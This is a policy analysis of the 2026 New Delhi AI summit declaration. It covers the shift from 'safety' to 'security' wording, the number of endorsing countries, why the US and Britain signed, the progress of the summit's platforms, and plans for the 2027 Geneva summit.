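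The Paris statement was not binding either, but it went further. Its priorities included AI that was safe as well as secure and trustworthy, and better coordination of international AI governance. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Park declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. Word counts are crude, but the decline matches a change in content. Governments and companies agreed at Bletchley Park that states should test the next generation of models before release, whereas governments in New Delhi praised industry's voluntary efforts.

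The removal of "safety" was almost certainly deliberate. India's working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", while the matching section of the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The group had also proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which appears to be what the declaration calls the Trusted AI Commons. Similarly, "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment".

Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" before India did. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the United States turned its own safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both institutes also took on a stronger focus on national security, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. "Security" can therefore cover some of the worst dangers of advanced AI, but it fits less well with others,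 such as a model that deceives its own developers or a medical system that gives patients bad advice.

In his speech on 19 February, Modi presented a framework for AI called MANAV, the Hindi word for "human". Kapoor reports that its five letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and validity and legitimacy. Modi's framework thus included "governance" and "inclusive", two words that did not get into the text that other governments had to approve.

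### How many countries endorsed it?

The number of endorsers rose for several days, and many accounts of it confuse countries with organisations. Vaishnaw told reporters on 20 February that the total had passed 70, compared with about 60 in Paris, and that he expected more because the summit would last another day (Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026)). The total was 88 by the next day (ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026)), and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised it to 91 by 24 February (Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026)).

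The foreign ministry's list of 92 consists of the 90 states, the European Union and the UN's agricultural development fund. Both organisations had endorsed the declaration by 21 February, so the "88 nations" in the headlines were presumably 86 nations and the two organisations. One of the Carnegie India essays mistakenly adds the EU and the UN fund to a count of 92 countries, which would make 94.

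Even with 90 states, the New Delhi declaration had far more endorsements than the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries endorsed, or the Paris statement, which 58 signed. Europe was still better represented than Africa. It was also the first declaration in the series since Bletchley Park that both the United States and China supported.

### Why the United States signed this time

The usual explanation is that the New Delhi text is voluntary. MeriTalk, an American news site that covers government technology, notes that the text's emphasis on industry-led measures fits the Trump administration's position. The Asia Group argues that non-binding frameworks made it easier for very different countries to take part.

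This is only a partial explanation, because the Paris statement was not binding either and the United States still refused to sign it. The more important difference is the wording. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity or the environment by name, the parts of the Paris text that had reportedly put the Americans off. It refers to "multistakeholder" cooperation, which gives companies a role beside governments, and to "access" where the working group had said "inclusion". The environmental section is about energy efficiency, which also saves companies money. The preamble adds that governments will respect national sovereignty.

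Kratsios rejected global governance of AI on 20 February, and the summit adopted the declaration the next day. Nothing in the declaration contradicts what he said, so the administration could sign it without changing its position.

Britain's decision to sign is harder to explain by the wording. The New Delhi text has a section on security, which Britain had found neglected in Paris, but the text is even vaguer than the Paris one about global governance, Britain's other complaint. The British government may have decided that refusing a second time, this time without the United States, would do more harm than good.

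India won wide agreement largely through weak wording. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the text, and demanding commitments could hardly have satisfied all four. Singh and colleagues see the endorsements as proof that a country from the Global South can set the terms of a major international discussion about technology. India chose the subjects, but the changes to its section titles suggest that other governments strongly influenced the terms.

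The bargain may still have been reasonable for India. Stronger language on safety or inclusion would also have been voluntary, so India gave up wording that no one could have enforced. In return, it won the support of the United States, whose companies supply much of the technology India wants to spread. But the declaration leaves later governments little to build on. It contains no promise that a campaigner could cite to press a company to test its models, or that a poor country could cite to seek access to chips.

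*What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) offers a more general explanation for the result. India has repeatedly proposed online collections of tools and good practices, including one on digital public infrastructure during its G20 presidency and a cybersecurity portal at the UN. Basu argues that such projects strengthen India's standing as a leader of the Global South without requiring it to take sides between the United States, Europe, Russia and China. India needs partners among all of them, so it avoids ideological commitments that could upset one.

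Basu thinks the collections have some use, because developing countries can draw on them without conditions. But he warns that a list of good practices cannot replace technology transfer, fair access to infrastructure or money to carry out the ideas. If governments choose the examples, the lists may also leave out projects' failures and critics' objections.

### Which platforms were working?

The Global AI Impact Commons was the quickest to get started. It was already online when the Carnegie Endowment published the Carnegie India essays in April 2026, and it had opened with more than 80 examples from over 30 countries. Each entry uses the same format to describe what the system does, its results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed. A health ministry can therefore compare several diagnostic tools and see whether it has the resources to run one.

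Singh and colleagues give the example of Adalat AI, a system that Indian courts use. According to its Commons entry, it needs few resources and has succeeded partly because of India's common-law tradition, which many African countries share. African courts are now trying it. The Commons is meant to encourage this sort of copying, though Singh and colleagues do not attribute the African trials to the website.

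The Commons still needs a permanent organisation, steady funding, and people to check new entries and update old ones. Singh and colleagues warn that without these it could become an unreliable archive. They also suggest adding projects that failed or harmed users. Such entries would answer part of Basu's objection and might save other governments more money than additional success stories would.

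The other platforms had further to go:

- **The Trusted AI Commons** had partner countries when the summit closed but had not formally launched. If it offers good tests in many languages, it could help governments that cannot afford to develop their own.
- **The science network** began with a list of partners. Its value will depend on whether richer institutions let poorer ones use their computers and data.
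- **The platform for social empowerment** was still under development, by the declaration's own description.
- **MAITRI**, the resource-sharing platform, was still at the planning stage in May.

It is unclear how far these four had advanced by late 2026. The handbooks and principles were finished from the start, so progress depends on whether governments follow them. India is a good test because it signed the principles on efficient AI, which call for systems that use energy and water carefully. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that water use by Indian data centres will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, and point out that India has no binding sustainability requirements for the centres.

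The government has not set a clear measure of success either. In March, when members of parliament asked about the summit's results, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that the summit was meant to encourage collaboration and investment, not to estimate economic growth or jobs. He said the IndiaAI Mission would take the discussions forward. This is a fair answer about a conference, but it fits poorly with Kwatra's emphasis on outcomes.

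### Geneva in 2027

President Guy Parmelin of Switzerland announced in New Delhi that his country was ready to host the next summit and that the United Arab Emirates would follow in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, the city's main exhibition centre. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". It lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which includes the word that India left out of its declaration.

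Switzerland has kept some of India's ideas. Its environment and communications minister, Albert Rösti, said in July that the participation of developing countries would be one of the summit's main subjects, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wanted closer links between standards, science and practical uses. Like India, Switzerland is inviting others to hold preparatory events, called "Road to Geneva". But the main event will last only two days, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates its cost at about six million Swiss francs, roughly what India had spent by March on a much larger gathering. Sponsors may contribute but will have no influence on the agenda or the political results.

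The government chose Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist, to lead the preparations. She was director-general of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Four months before her appointment, Singh and colleagues suggested that Switzerland start a discussion about a CERN-like institution for AI. Countries would share the cost of its expert staff and equipment, and it would independently examine models for governments and small companies that cannot do so themselves. It would be more useful to developing countries than a website and would revive the interest in testing that began at Bletchley Park. Switzerland has not adopted the proposal, but Gianotti knows better than most people how such an institution works.

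Geneva will also have more competition than New Delhi did. The UN's second dialogue on AI governance, open to all 193 member states, is due in New York in May 2027, a month before Geneva. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN has so far authorised no further sessions after that one. China is also setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Developing countries that want help with AI will be able to ask for it in all three places.
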